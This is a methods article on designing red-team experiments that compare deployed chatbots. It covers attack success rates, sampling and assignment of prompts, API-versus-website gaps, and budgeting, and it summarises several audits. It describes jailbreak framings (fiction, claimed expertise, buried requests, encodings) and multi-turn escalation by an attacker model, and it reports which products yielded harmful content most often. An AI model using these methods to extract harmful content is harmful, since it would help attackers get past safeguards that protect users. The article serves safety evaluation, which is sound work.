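# Designing red-team experiments across several deployed chatbots: budgets, random selection and pilot screening of prompts

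## What a red-team comparison of chatbots measures

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before malicious users do. Testers attack an AI chatbot mostly by writing to it. They ask for something it should withhold, often disguising the request, and read the reply. Companies use the method to find weaknesses in their own products, and researchers and public bodies also use it to compare products. For example, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, compared how companion apps and general-purpose chatbots handled users in suicidal crisis. They counted an average of 15.1 "red-flag" instances per trial in the companion apps and 5.0 in the general-purpose chatbots. Readers need to know what such a comparison measures before they can use it.

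In this invented example, a small team wants to compare five public chatbots. The team starts with 200 *base prompts*, which are plain harmful requests, such as one for help building a phishing website. It writes three versions of each by adding a different *framing*: a fictional story, a claim to be a security professional, or a long, innocent-looking task with the request buried inside. The resulting 600 adversarial prompts are the *candidate pool*. A *run* is one prompt, or one scripted conversation, given once to one chatbot. Testing the whole pool on all five chatbots would take 3,000 runs, but the team only has time to run and score 500.

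The team makes most of the decisions that shape the result before the conversations start. It decides what it wants to know, what will count as a harmful answer, and how to divide the 500 runs among the five chatbots. It could send the same 100 prompts to every chatbot (a *crossed design*), split 500 prompts randomly among the chatbots, 100 each (a *split design*), or use fewer prompts and try each several times. It also picks the prompts, perhaps after a small pilot, and decides who will send which prompt to which chatbot, and when. After the conversations, a *judge*, human or model, marks each answer as a success or failure for the attacker. The share of successes is the *attack success rate*, or ASR. If 22 of the 100 prompts sent to one chatbot draw out harmful content, its ASR is 22%.

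### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

How the team should pick its prompts depends on whether it wants to find out if and how a chatbot fails, or how often each chatbot fails.

Hand-picking prompts is fine when searching for failures, and usually works better than choosing them at random. Microsoft's AI red team has tested more than 100 products, and Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe a typical finding in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. A model that accepts both images and text usually refused illegal requests in writing, but often complied when the testers laid the same kind of instructions over a picture. Establishing that weakness doesn't require a representative sample. A tester who suspects that image inputs are vulnerable should test them directly and skip attacks that have no chance of working. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues say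 that trying advanced encodings on a small model that cannot decode them is likely a waste of resources.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, particularly when the red team had little access or few resources. The outcome can also change with who is on the team, what instructions they work under and how many rounds of attack they get. If testers get no troubling transcripts from one chatbot and three from another, the difference may only reflect how they divided their time.

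Finding a prompt that produces one harmful answer also doesn't establish a rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the team still may not know how likely that prompt or similar ones are to produce another. To measure frequency in a test of gender stereotypes in an image generator, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

The invented study shows how much finding failures can conflict with measuring how often they occur. Suppose chatbot A would produce harmful content for 60 of the 600 prompts in the pool, a rate of 10%. An experienced tester picks the 100 prompts that look most promising and finds 40 of the 60 failures. This is an excellent search, since it finds two thirds of the failures with a sixth of the prompts. But it gives A an attack success rate (ASR) of 40%, four times its rate on the pool.

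The distortion may not cancel out even though every chatbot faces the same 100 prompts. If the tester learned to red-team on chatbot A, the chosen prompts will lean towards whatever works on A. Chatbot B might also fail on 60 prompts in the pool, mostly different ones, but show an ASR of only 15% on the tester's selection. The study would then report a gap of 25 points between two chatbots that are equally weak on the pool.

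### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of when two attack success rates (ASRs) can validly be compared. All six authors work at Microsoft. Their argument applies to ASRs, and they exempt red teaming that only looks for examples of failure. An earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), took the stricter position that ASRs generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later paper is more useful to a team that intends to compare them anyway, because it sets out conditions under which the comparison is sound.

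Their starting point is that an ASR is an estimate. The thing it estimates, the *estimand*, is a probability out in the world, and a team has to define it before it can say whether the estimate is any good. The definition takes three ingredients, which together they call a probabilistic threat model:

- a success criterion *s*, which settles for any answer whether it really is the kind of behaviour the study is about;
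- a goal distribution *D*, which settles which harmful requests matter and how much weight each gets;
- the conditions *C* of the attack, such as what the attacker knows, what resources the attacker has and which methods are allowed.

Write *p* for a base prompt, τ(*p*) for the same request inside a framing, and *L*(τ(*p*)) for the chatbot's answer. In the simplest case, with one try per request, the estimand is

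α = Pr[ *s*( *L*(τ(*p*)); *p* ) = 1 ], for *p* drawn at random from *D*, under conditions *C*.

The team cannot observe α. It has *n* particular base prompts in place of *D* and a judge *J* in place of *s*, so it computes

ASR = (1/*n*) × the sum of *J*( *L*(τ(*pᵢ*)); *pᵢ* ) over its *n* prompts.

Both formulas score the answer against the base prompt *p*, regardless of the disguise. A chatbot has therefore not failed if it responds to the fictional framing with a story that contains no usable help.

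Each ingredient is a choice, and a precise definition is not necessarily a sensible one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting any answer that contains the word "hibiscus" as undesirable, which is exact but has nothing to do with safety. Studies of jailbreaks (prompts or settings that get a model past its safety training) usually treat refusal as safe and compliance as unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers increasingly question this choice too.

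The goal distribution is easier to overlook, and it can decide the ranking by itself. Suppose chatbot A gives harmful answers to 30% of fraud requests and 10% of weapons requests, while chatbot B does so for 15% and 20%. If four fifths of the requests that matter concern fraud, the overall rates are 26% for A and 16% for B. If four fifths concern weapons, the rates are 14% and 19%, and A is safer. Both rankings are correct for their own mix of requests, so a single ranking is incomplete unless the team names its *target population of prompts*, the harmful requests about which it wants to draw a conclusion.

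### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues explain their two conditions with a hypothetical clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of patients on standard care. These percentages are facts about the patients in the trial. Saying that the treatment would help other patients too is an inference from a sample to a population. Calling it "superior" is an evaluation, because it assumes that three-year survival is the right measure and that side effects, cost and access do not outweigh it. Similarly, "Chatbot A gave harmful answers to 22 of our prompts and B to 14" describes a test, while "B is safer" generalizes beyond those prompts and assumes that the number of harmful answers is the right measure of safety.

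Now suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on standard care. Any reader would reject the comparison, no matter how many patients were enrolled or how small the p-value was, because the two estimands differ and more data would only make the estimate of the wrong difference more precise. *Conceptual coherence* is the requirement that the estimands be worth comparing.

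Chouldechova and colleagues find that some red-team studies compare attacks on unequal terms, for instance by giving one attack hundreds of tries per request and its rival a single try. They make a similar complaint about claims that a model is more vulnerable on one topic than on another. Nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the prompts, so those on adult content may be much easier for the model to handle safely than those on hate speech. The comparison would make sense if both sets of prompts mirrored what real users ask, because it would then show how often the product responds unsafely on each topic in ordinary use.

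Their main example compares two attack methods on one model. In a comparison of chatbots, the chatbots take the place of the treatments and the prompts take the place of the patients. Coherence then means holding *s*, *D* and *C* fixed while only *L* changes. A careful team can mostly manage this, but small inconsistencies can still occur, as when testers try again after a refusal from the chatbot they find interesting but move on after a refusal from the others.

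The other condition, *measurement validity*, is that each ASR measures its estimand. Both the prompts and the judge can undermine it. Some "harmful" prompt sets contain requests that are fine for a chatbot to answer, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found automated judges, on average, only slightly better than chance. These are biases, so a larger sample does not shrink them, and they often can't be fixed once the runs are over. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own case study because the logged data from earlier work was not detailed enough to reanalyse.

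Chouldechova and colleagues argue that giving every chatbot the same prompts and using the same judge is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. It is not sufficient because the same test can measure different things in different systems. They give the example of a developer who trains a new version of a system on the benchmark that evaluators later use to test it. The score improves but no longer measures what it did before. Encoded prompts raise a related problem for chatbots, because a small model that cannot read the encoding produces nothing harmful and gets a low attack success rate (ASR). That figure is correct if the estimand is the harm an attacker can extract by that method, but it is not evidence of better safety training.

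The procedures don't have to be identical either, because different procedures can measure the same thing. To compare toxic speech in English and French, as they point out, evaluators need one definition and two sets of test material. Red teaming is a harder case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists red teams' ability to adapt their attacks to each system as an advantage, but adapted attacks mean different prompts for each chatbot. A team could still make a coherent comparison by choosing a suitable estimand, such as the chance that a tester with a given level of skill gets a given harmful answer within 30 minutes. It would then have to keep the testers' skill and time equal across chatbots, rather than the wording of the prompts. The invented team has taken the more common and cheaper route of using a fixed pool of 600 prompts, so the fairness of its comparison depends largely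 on how it chooses and distributes them.

### Random selection and random assignment

A team can use *random selection* to choose which prompts from the pool to test, and *random assignment* to choose which chatbot, tester or time slot each prompt goes to. People often call both "randomised" without distinguishing them, though they support different conclusions.

In random selection, every prompt has a known, non-zero probability of entering the study. If the team numbers its 600 prompts and lets a computer draw 100, each has a one-in-six chance. Asking a colleague to name 100 prompts "at random" is not random selection, because nobody knows how often the colleague would pick each prompt, or whether some would ever come up. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Sampling*, a guide for people who run field experiments, explains this with a smaller example. With a proper draw, the sample's attack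 success rate (ASR) may be higher or lower than the whole pool's, but the average over repeated draws would match it. The team can also calculate how far off a single draw is likely to be.

Random selection supports a conclusion about the pool of prompts, but it can't show whether the pool resembles the requests that matter. Survey researchers call the list from which a sample is drawn the *sampling frame*, and EGAP warns that such lists both miss units that belong to the population and include units that do not. If the 600 prompts contain nothing about self-harm, neither will any sample of them. If the prompt writers refined their framings on chatbot A until they worked, a random hundred will have the same bias against A as the full set.

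Even with a good pool of prompts, the team must decide whether its claim covers only the prompts it ran or similar ones too. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The second figure is more uncertain because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. In NIST's analysis of 22 language models, some pairs may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider one. The same can happen with red-team prompts. Chatbot B may clearly beat chatbot A on the 100 prompts the team ran, while the evidence that it would do so on another 100 similar prompts is weak.

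Random assignment helps make the comparison between chatbots fair. In the split design, each chatbot gets different prompts, and a person assigning them might give one chatbot most of the hardest ones. Having a computer assign them at random avoids this bias. In the crossed design, every chatbot gets every prompt, so the prompts do not need to be assigned. (Clinical trials usually cannot do this, because the first treatment changes the patient who receives the next.) The team still has to assign testers and time slots, and doing so at random avoids the same kind of bias.

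Random assignment also has limits. It makes the groups of prompts alike on average, but any single split can still be uneven. If two chatbots would each fail on 20% of the pool and each gets a hundred random prompts, their ASRs will differ by ten points or more in roughly one study out of ten through luck alone. Random assignment also doesn't correct for a judge who reads one chatbot's style more harshly or for a poor definition of harm, and it doesn't make the prompts representative. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) distinguishes *internal validity*, where the conclusion holds for the units in the study, from *external validity*, where it holds for a broader population. Randomising the treatment secures only internal validity, because external validity depends on how the units came into the study.

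The survey experiment is a closer model for selecting prompts than the clinical trial. *Rejective Sampling, Rerandomization and Regression Adjustment in Survey Experiments* (2021) describes it as two steps, a random sample of units and then a random assignment of the sampled units to the arms of the study. Clinical trials are strict about assignment but much looser about selection. Researchers frequently run them on an unrepresentative subset of the patients they care about, according to *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021), and the resulting bias can exceed the bias within an observational study. Survey researchers often find the sampling step expensive or impossible because people are hard to reach and some decline to take part, but a team with 600 prompts in a spreadsheet can draw its sample in a few seconds.

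If the hypothetical team picks its 500 favourite prompts instead of sampling from the pool, but assigns them to the chatbots at random, it can still conclude that B resisted those prompts better than A, allowing for chance differences in the assignment, but it cannot estimate how often either chatbot would fail on the whole pool. If the team samples properly but lets each tester work on the chatbot they know best, the prompts represent the pool well enough, but the difference between 22% and 14% may be due to the testers.

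## Testing deployed products rather than bare models

A comparison of "ChatGPT" with "Gemini", as the public uses them, is a comparison of two products, each of which a company has built around one language model or sometimes several. Developers can instead reach the models through the *API*, an interface that lets their own programs send text to a model and collect the answer. Most researchers also test through the API, because it is cheap and easy to automate.

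Testing a chatbot through its API can give a different result from testing it on its public website. *Online Harms AI Audit*, a McGill University study by Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), used the same attack method on both. Through the API, ChatGPT and Gemini had the same attack success rate (ASR), 62%. On the public websites, ChatGPT's rate was 38% and Gemini's was 67%. A team that tested only the APIs would have found no difference between the two products and missed the 29-point gap on the free websites.

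### What a product adds to its model

Companies usually place hidden instructions, the *system prompt*, before every conversation in their apps. These can set the chatbot's tone, list topics to avoid and explain how to respond when a user seems distressed. An API request normally carries no such instructions unless the developer writes some. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tried to recreate the apps by adding publicly circulated system prompts to API requests. The API's answers became less consistent across repeats, as they are in the apps, but the average gap in test scores between the API and the apps fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 percentage points. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so the real ones could have a larger effect.

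Filters are separate programs that screen the user's message before the model answers, or the answer before the user sees it. Meta AI's filter stopped 87% of the conversations in the McGill audit, mostly at a harmless opening message, and the product sometimes locked the account for 24 hours afterwards. Meta AI's low ASR of 5% is accurate for the product, but it is weak evidence of how the underlying model would respond. APIs can have filters too. Steel and colleagues found that Gemini's API has an active child-safety filter and the other APIs do not, while OpenAI offers moderation to developers as a separate service. An API test therefore measures a product with fewer added components, and only approximates a test of the bare model.

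An app may also choose which model answers based on the user's subscription, how busy the servers are or what the user has written. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI announcement that ChatGPT might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a slower reasoning model, and reports no sign that the API did the same. Such switching is a particular problem for red teaming because adversarial prompts are likely to trigger it.

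Apps can remember, too. Many draw on a user's earlier conversations, whereas each API request starts from nothing unless a developer adds a memory.

Rules about age and accounts are harder for testers to see. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating whether ChatGPT users are under 18 from signals such as the age of the account and the time of day they use it. It applies restricted teen settings to users it estimates are minors and to those whose age is uncertain. A three-day-old test account used at odd hours could end up under those settings without the tester noticing. Meta also infers age, Anthropic limits its app to adults, and Google adds filters to parent-supervised children's accounts. Companies may therefore treat accounts with the same stated birthdate differently.

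### The McGill audit

Steel and colleagues based their audit on Bill C-34, a Canadian online-safety bill introduced in June 2026 that covers seven kinds of harmful content. They left out child sexual abuse material because of its legal status and wrote ten *target behaviours* for the other six, each a specific harmful output for the attacker to seek. Three concerned terrorism and violent extremism, two concerned child self-harm, and two concerned hatred. There was one each for violence, the bullying of children and non-consensual intimate images.

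They pursued each of the 10 targets in English and French. They used both the APIs and the websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but only the website of Meta AI, because Meta had no public API at the time. This gave seven combinations of product and access path. With three runs per target in each language and combination, the total was 10 × 2 × 7 × 3 = 420 valid runs, collected in May and June 2026.

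Each run was a conversation of up to 20 turns. One language model played the attacker, starting with a harmless related topic and working towards the target, and another judged every answer. A run counted as a success once an answer was convincing and specific enough to pass a fixed threshold.

| Product | ASR through the API | ASR on the website | Share of cells with a split verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
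| Gemini | 62% | 67% | 50% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% | 35% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% | 5% |
| Meta AI | not tested | 5% | 10% |

Overall, 145 of the 420 runs (35%) succeeded. Each ASR in the table is based on 60 runs, but those runs cover only ten targets, so they carry less information about harmful requests in general than 60 unrelated prompts would. The mix of targets also affects the ASR. Terrorism accounts for 18 of every 60 runs and bullying for six, because the audit has three terrorism targets and one bullying target. All four successes on Claude's website came from the six runs about intimate images, while two of Meta AI's six runs on that subject succeeded. Claude's website therefore looks worse than Meta AI's on intimate images, but six runs each are too few to be sure.

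Successful attacks also differ in severity, but an ASR counts them equally. For intimate images, the audit asked only for help finding and using tools, not for the images themselves. For self-harm, a chatbot could provide instructions that someone might follow directly. An ASR also doesn't measure what else a product does for a user at risk. Claude's website offered a crisis line or similar resource in 11 of its 12 self-harm runs, while Gemini's did so in only five. Across all the products, 49 self-harm runs included such an offer, and in three of them the chatbot still produced the harmful content.

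#### What the repeats show

The last column of the table concerns *cells*, each of which is one target in one language on one product through one access path. Each cell had three runs, and in 27% of the 140 cells the runs disagreed on whether the attack succeeded. A team that had run each cell only once would have recorded a clear success or refusal for every cell.

Steel and colleagues describe this instability as differing by product, but some of the difference is arithmetic. If an attack has a probability *p* of succeeding each time, three independent runs disagree with probability

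1 − *p*³ − (1 − *p*)³ = 3*p*(1 − *p*).

That is 75% when *p* is one half and about 14% when *p* is 5%. Claude's few split verdicts are therefore mostly what we would expect from its low ASR, and are weak evidence that it is steadier in any other sense.

ChatGPT is more informative. Half of its 120 runs succeeded, counting both access paths. If every cell had the same 50% chance, about three quarters of them should have split, but only 35% did. Most of the variation must lie between cells, with some attacks working nearly every time and others hardly ever. Repeating an attack guards against a lucky or unlucky single run, but it can't replace trying more kinds of request. (How to divide a fixed number of runs between the two needs a calculation of its own.)

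Steel and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker wrote new messages each time, so a split verdict might reflect a better-worded attack as easily as a change in the chatbot. Separating the two would require replaying the same messages. The invented team from the opening section could do this without extra work because its 600 prompts are fixed.

#### What it cost

Steel and colleagues could use only about 58% of their attempted runs. They discarded the rest because of faults on the attacker's side, such as writing in the wrong language or revealing that the conversation was a test. At that yield, 420 valid runs take roughly 720 attempts, and a team that needs 500 should plan for about 860. Fixed prompts avoid these faults, but sessions can still be interrupted and accounts locked, and the scoring rules should cover those cases. The team should also check whether the discarded runs are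 concentrated in particular categories or languages. If the attacker model fails more often on the worst requests or in French, the remaining runs will no longer have the intended mix.

The audit made roughly 26,000 API requests, including discarded attempts, which cost about $42 in fees: $17 each for Claude and ChatGPT, $7 for the judging and $1 for Gemini. Steel and colleagues conclude that routine auditing is cheap, which is clearly true of the API fees. The $42 doesn't cover the work of building the software and reviewing the transcripts. It also excludes the attacker model, which ran on a university's own hardware, and the website runs, which used free accounts.

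Researchers who test chatbots through their websites are likely to run out of time before money. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries in any three hours and waited two hours whenever a site showed a message to slow down. They warn that companies' terms of service may forbid automated browsing, even for research.

### What changed during the audit

ChatGPT's ASR dropped from 62% through the API to 38% on the website, which could be due to the website's added protections, a difference in models or both. Steel and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API. On the website, their free account got the smaller GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and the more powerful GPT-5.5 the other 7%, and some conversations started with GPT-5.5 and switched partway through. They chose GPT-5.3-chat because its abilities fall between those of the two website models, but the API and website tests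 still used different models.

How much this matters depends on the estimand, the quantity the study set out to measure. If it is the risk to someone using ChatGPT's free website in June 2026, 38% is a fair estimate for the audit's ten targets, whichever models produced it, because the switching is part of the product. But that figure is nearly useless for judging whether OpenAI's website protections work. Gemini's website also alternated between two models, using a newer one 60% of the time and a lighter one 40%, so its small rise from 62% to 67% is equally hard to interpret.

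Google then released a new Gemini model while the audit was running. Steel and colleagues repeated the full set of API runs on it, which gave them 60 valid runs on each version with the same targets, attacker and judge. They kept the older runs out of the audit's totals. The overall ASR went from 58% to 62%, a difference well within chance. The parts moved much more:

| Gemini through the API | Older version | Newer version |
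|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Bullying of children | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Terrorism, English only | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Non-consensual intimate images | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| All targets, English | 57% | 77% |
| All targets, French | 60% | 47% |

Anyone who looked only at the total would see no change, but a parent worried about self-harm and a school worried about bullying would see large changes in opposite directions. The bullying result calls for some caution because it rests on a single target tried three times in each of two languages, and among several small groups one or two will usually shift by luck. Still, a swing from one success in six to six in six is large for chance alone.

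A team comparing chatbots can be misled if a new version is released between two sets of tests. If Steel and colleagues had run Gemini's English prompts in the week before the release and its French prompts in the week after, they would have found 57% and 47% and might have reported that Gemini was safer in French. The older version showed no such gap, and the newer one showed a gap three times as large.

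All four websites had memory features that drew on past conversations. Most had them on by default, and some offered no way to turn them off. Steel and colleagues began with fresh accounts but had to use each for many runs, so an early attack could have made a chatbot more guarded or more compliant in later runs. They searched the transcripts for references to earlier conversations and found none, though a chatbot could be influenced by a conversation without mentioning it.

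In a crossed design, every chatbot gets every prompt. If a chatbot's memory is switched on, its answer to prompt 80 may be affected by the prompts that came before. Using a new account for every conversation would solve the problem, but companies make that very difficult with phone checks and software that recognises a returning device.

### Why API results may not carry over

The evidence suggests that the difference between an app and its API varies from chatbot to chatbot, so a team that tests only the APIs could get the ranking wrong.

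Kirgis and colleagues studied how ChatGPT responds to users who are slipping into delusions or conspiracy theories. They continued each of 14 opening messages for 20 turns, with another language model playing the user. They tested each opening message on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the API and the chat interface, for a total of 56 conversations. For the chat interface, research assistants copied the messages across by hand. Two research assistants then graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

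| Average score per turn | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, chat | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much better in the chat interface than through the API, while ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly worse. With only 14 conversations on each side, the ChatGPT-5 difference in harmful behaviours could be due to chance. The API also greatly exaggerated ChatGPT-5's lead over ChatGPT-4o in helpful behaviours. ChatGPT-5 scored about 17 times as high through the API, but only about a third higher in the chat interface. OpenAI had described these API models as the ones used in ChatGPT, so careless matching by the researchers doesn't explain the mismatch.

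They also compared their October 2025 API results with a mid-August run of the same 14 openings. In August, ChatGPT-5's harmful behaviours outweighed its helpful ones by roughly ten to one. By October, the helpful ones were well ahead under the same model name, gpt-5-chat-latest. OpenAI can point that name at a new version at any time.

Wang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, using ordinary benchmarks rather than attacks. Between March and May 2026, they put each question to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families, five times through the API and five times in the app. The nine benchmarks covered reasoning, knowledge, social bias and *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or side with them. The researchers switched off memory and, where possible, web search. They used a fresh browser for each trial and submitted each question to the API and the app within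 seconds of each other.

All seven systems scored lower in the app than through the API, by 3.4 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). The apps were also less repeatable. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in the app, compared with 96.9% through the API. Changing the API's sampling settings, which control how random the answers are, did not explain the difference in scores.

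The gap between API and app scores varied widely between systems. On the sycophancy benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points worse in the app, while GPT-5.3 Instant scored three points better. Some rankings also reversed. GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant on social bias through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lost in the app (90.8% to 93.9%). Across the nine benchmarks, the average correlation between the API and app rankings was only 0.52, where 1 would mean identical order. The two rankings agreed more closely when the systems' scores were further apart. These benchmarks don't measure resistance to attack, so the 3.4 points should not be used to correct an ASR.

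Studies of behaviour closer to safety also find differences between web and API versions, and the direction varies by chatbot. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, collected 57,000 responses from four chatbots. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were more sycophantic on their websites than through their APIs, and DeepSeek was less so. When the four measured forms of sycophancy were pooled, Claude had the lowest rate of the four chatbots through the API (45%) but the second highest on the web (64%). *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far chatbots endorsed pseudo-scientific claims. GPT-4.1 scored higher through the API (35 against 13), and Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on the web (36 against 15). In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) report systematic differences in how the web and API versions of both ChatGPT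 and Gemini moderate sensitive statements. According to Klem and Peters, the web versions were stricter.

Two studies, one by Wang and colleagues and one by Klem and Peters, used material from the same benchmark to test whether GPT-5.3 sides with whichever party in a quarrel is asking. Wang and colleagues found slightly less of this in the app than through the API, while Klem and Peters found 24 points more in the app. Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT Enterprise accounts. A different type of account, collection date or sample of quarrels could each explain the discrepancy, but the published results don't show which does.

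API testing is still useful because many smaller companies build their own chatbots on these APIs, and for them the API result is more relevant. Adding a system prompt or other features isn't guaranteed to make a model safer, so Steel and colleagues go too far in calling the API result the safety "floor" for such products. The ASRs of Gemini and Claude were both a few points higher on the website than through the API, though differences that small could be due to chance.

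### Conditions to fix or record

A team comparing public chatbots should test the apps or websites themselves, and settle six conditions before the first run.

Testers should record the model name shown on the screen at every turn, since it can change within a conversation. If the apps offer a choice of model, testers should choose the same way in each, for example by always using the default. For API runs, a dated model name is safer than one ending in "latest". Neither the displayed name nor a dated API name proves which model is running. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that an app and an API with matching names used the same underlying model.

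Free and paid accounts may get different models, limits and filters. Wang and colleagues had Enterprise accounts for ChatGPT and individual paid plans for Claude and Gemini, so they chose not to compare the companies. A team that wants to compare companies needs equivalent tiers, and the free tier is the easiest to match. The team should also record each account's stated age and creation date, because of the age rules.

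In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent sensitive queries to 15 models from 12 locations and found that moderation varied substantially by location. Region can affect other settings too. Meta AI's memory works the same way in Canada and the United States but is more restricted in Europe. All testers should therefore connect from one country, preferably through one network.

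The team should record the date and time of every run. Testing all the chatbots over the same few days in a random order, rather than finishing one before starting the next, limits how much an update can distort the results. If a new version appears halfway through, the team can rerun the affected part, as the McGill researchers did, or report the two versions separately.

Every run should start in a new conversation, ideally in a browser with no stored cookies or history. A new chat window alone is not enough if the account carries information over.

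Where a product allows it, testers should turn memory off or use a temporary chat, as Kirgis and colleagues did. Where it doesn't, they can spread the runs over several accounts and record each run's account and its position in that account's history, to check later whether the ASR drifts as an account ages. Turning memory off makes the runs more independent, but it also narrows the estimand to how a chatbot responds to users it has no history with. Regular users, whose chatbots can draw on months of conversation, may get different answers.

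## Dividing a limited budget among prompts, chatbots and repeats

The hypothetical team could use its 500 runs to try 500 prompts once each or 50 prompts ten times each, and it could split the runs across two chatbots or five. These designs all use the same number of runs, but they differ in cost and in the precision of their attack success rates (ASRs).

### What a study pays for

A team writes and vets each prompt once, no matter how many chatbots receive it. Vetting means checking that the prompt asks for something harmful and isn't a near copy of another. Sending the prompt and scoring the answer take time on every run.

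Sending prompts through an API is cheap, as the McGill audit found, but message caps on public websites limit how fast testers can work. At Wang and colleagues' limit of 150 messages every three hours, a tester can send 100 single prompts to a chatbot in one sitting, while 100 scripted conversations of 20 messages each would take about 40 hours per chatbot. Some developers also prohibit outside red teaming and may suspend the accounts of people who do it, according to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online-safety regulator.

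Ofcom found no company that publishes the full cost of a red-team exercise, but it collected some partial figures. OpenAI had 50 outside experts test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, apparently at about $100 an hour, so their time would have cost between $50,000 and $200,000. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour and took eight months to collect nearly 40,000 prompts, or about 120 per person.

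Ofcom also costed a fictional exercise. A social media service wants to know whether its new chatbot will produce eating-disorder content. Its team writes some prompts by hand, uses a language model to turn them into 10,000 variations, and has automatic classifiers score the answers. Ofcom put the staff time at 143 person-days:

| Phase | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Assembling the team | 10 |
| Setting objectives and scope | 12 |
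| Developing scenarios | 21 |
| Running the tests | 55 |
| Analysing the results | 30 |
| Writing the report | 15 |

Assembling, planning and reporting take 58 of those days, and would probably take nearly as long for 1,000 prompts as for 10,000. Ofcom meant the estimate only to indicate the scale of a company's first exercise, and left out computing costs.

The estimate also depends heavily on automatic scoring. If people scored all 10,000 answers at five minutes each (an invented figure), scoring alone would take 104 eight-hour days. One of Ofcom's interviewees said that red teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content. At five minutes an answer, the invented team's 500 runs need about 42 hours of scoring, so it would take at least three people to keep each person's share under 20 hours.

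### More prompts or more repeats

An ASR varies by chance because a different sample of prompts would have been easier or harder, and because the same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these the data variance and the prediction variance.

Suppose prompt *i* succeeds against a chatbot with probability *pᵢ* on each try. *B*, the variance between prompts, is the variance of *pᵢ* across the target population. *W*, the variance within a prompt, is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), which is zero for a prompt that always or never works and largest for one that works half the time. If the team draws *m* prompts at random and tries each *k* times, the variance of the chatbot's ASR is

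*B*/*m* + *W*/(*mk*).

The square root of this variance is the standard error, which is how far the ASR typically is from the estimand by chance. Adding prompts shrinks both terms, while adding repeats shrinks only the second.

The team can roughly estimate *B* and *W* by trying a few dozen random prompts twice each. The share of prompts whose two verdicts differ will be about 2*W*. The two variances add up to α(1 − α), where α is the chatbot's true one-try success rate, so the team can estimate *B* by using the measured ASR for α and subtracting *W*. For example, if the ASR is 30% and the verdicts differ on 14% of prompts, *W* is about 0.07 and *B* is about 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.07 = 0.14.

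With those values, 300 runs on one chatbot give very different standard errors depending on how the team divides them:

| Division of 300 runs | Standard error for similar prompts in general | Standard error for these prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, once each | 2.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 100 prompts, three times each | 4.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 30 prompts, ten times each | 7.0 points | 1.5 points |

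The last column leaves out *B* because a claim about the tested prompts alone doesn't depend on which prompts the team drew. For such a claim, all three plans are equally precise. For a claim about similar prompts, the 30-prompt plan is much less precise, and even a million tries per prompt would only reduce its standard error to 6.8 points. An analyst who treats its 300 runs as 300 independent results will calculate a standard error of 2.6 points and badly overstate the precision.

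The share of the variance that lies between prompts, *B*/(*B* + *W*), determines how much repeats can help. It is two thirds in the invented case. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found shares from 0.59 to 0.95 for several models on a coding benchmark. At 0.59, unlimited repeats would cut the standard error by 23%, and at 0.95 by less than 3%. Doubling the number of prompts would cut it by 29% at any share. Attacks may differ from coding tasks. ChatGPT's results in the McGill audit, which ran each cell three times, still imply a share of about 0.53, even though the attacker's changing messages added variation within cells.

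#### Near copies

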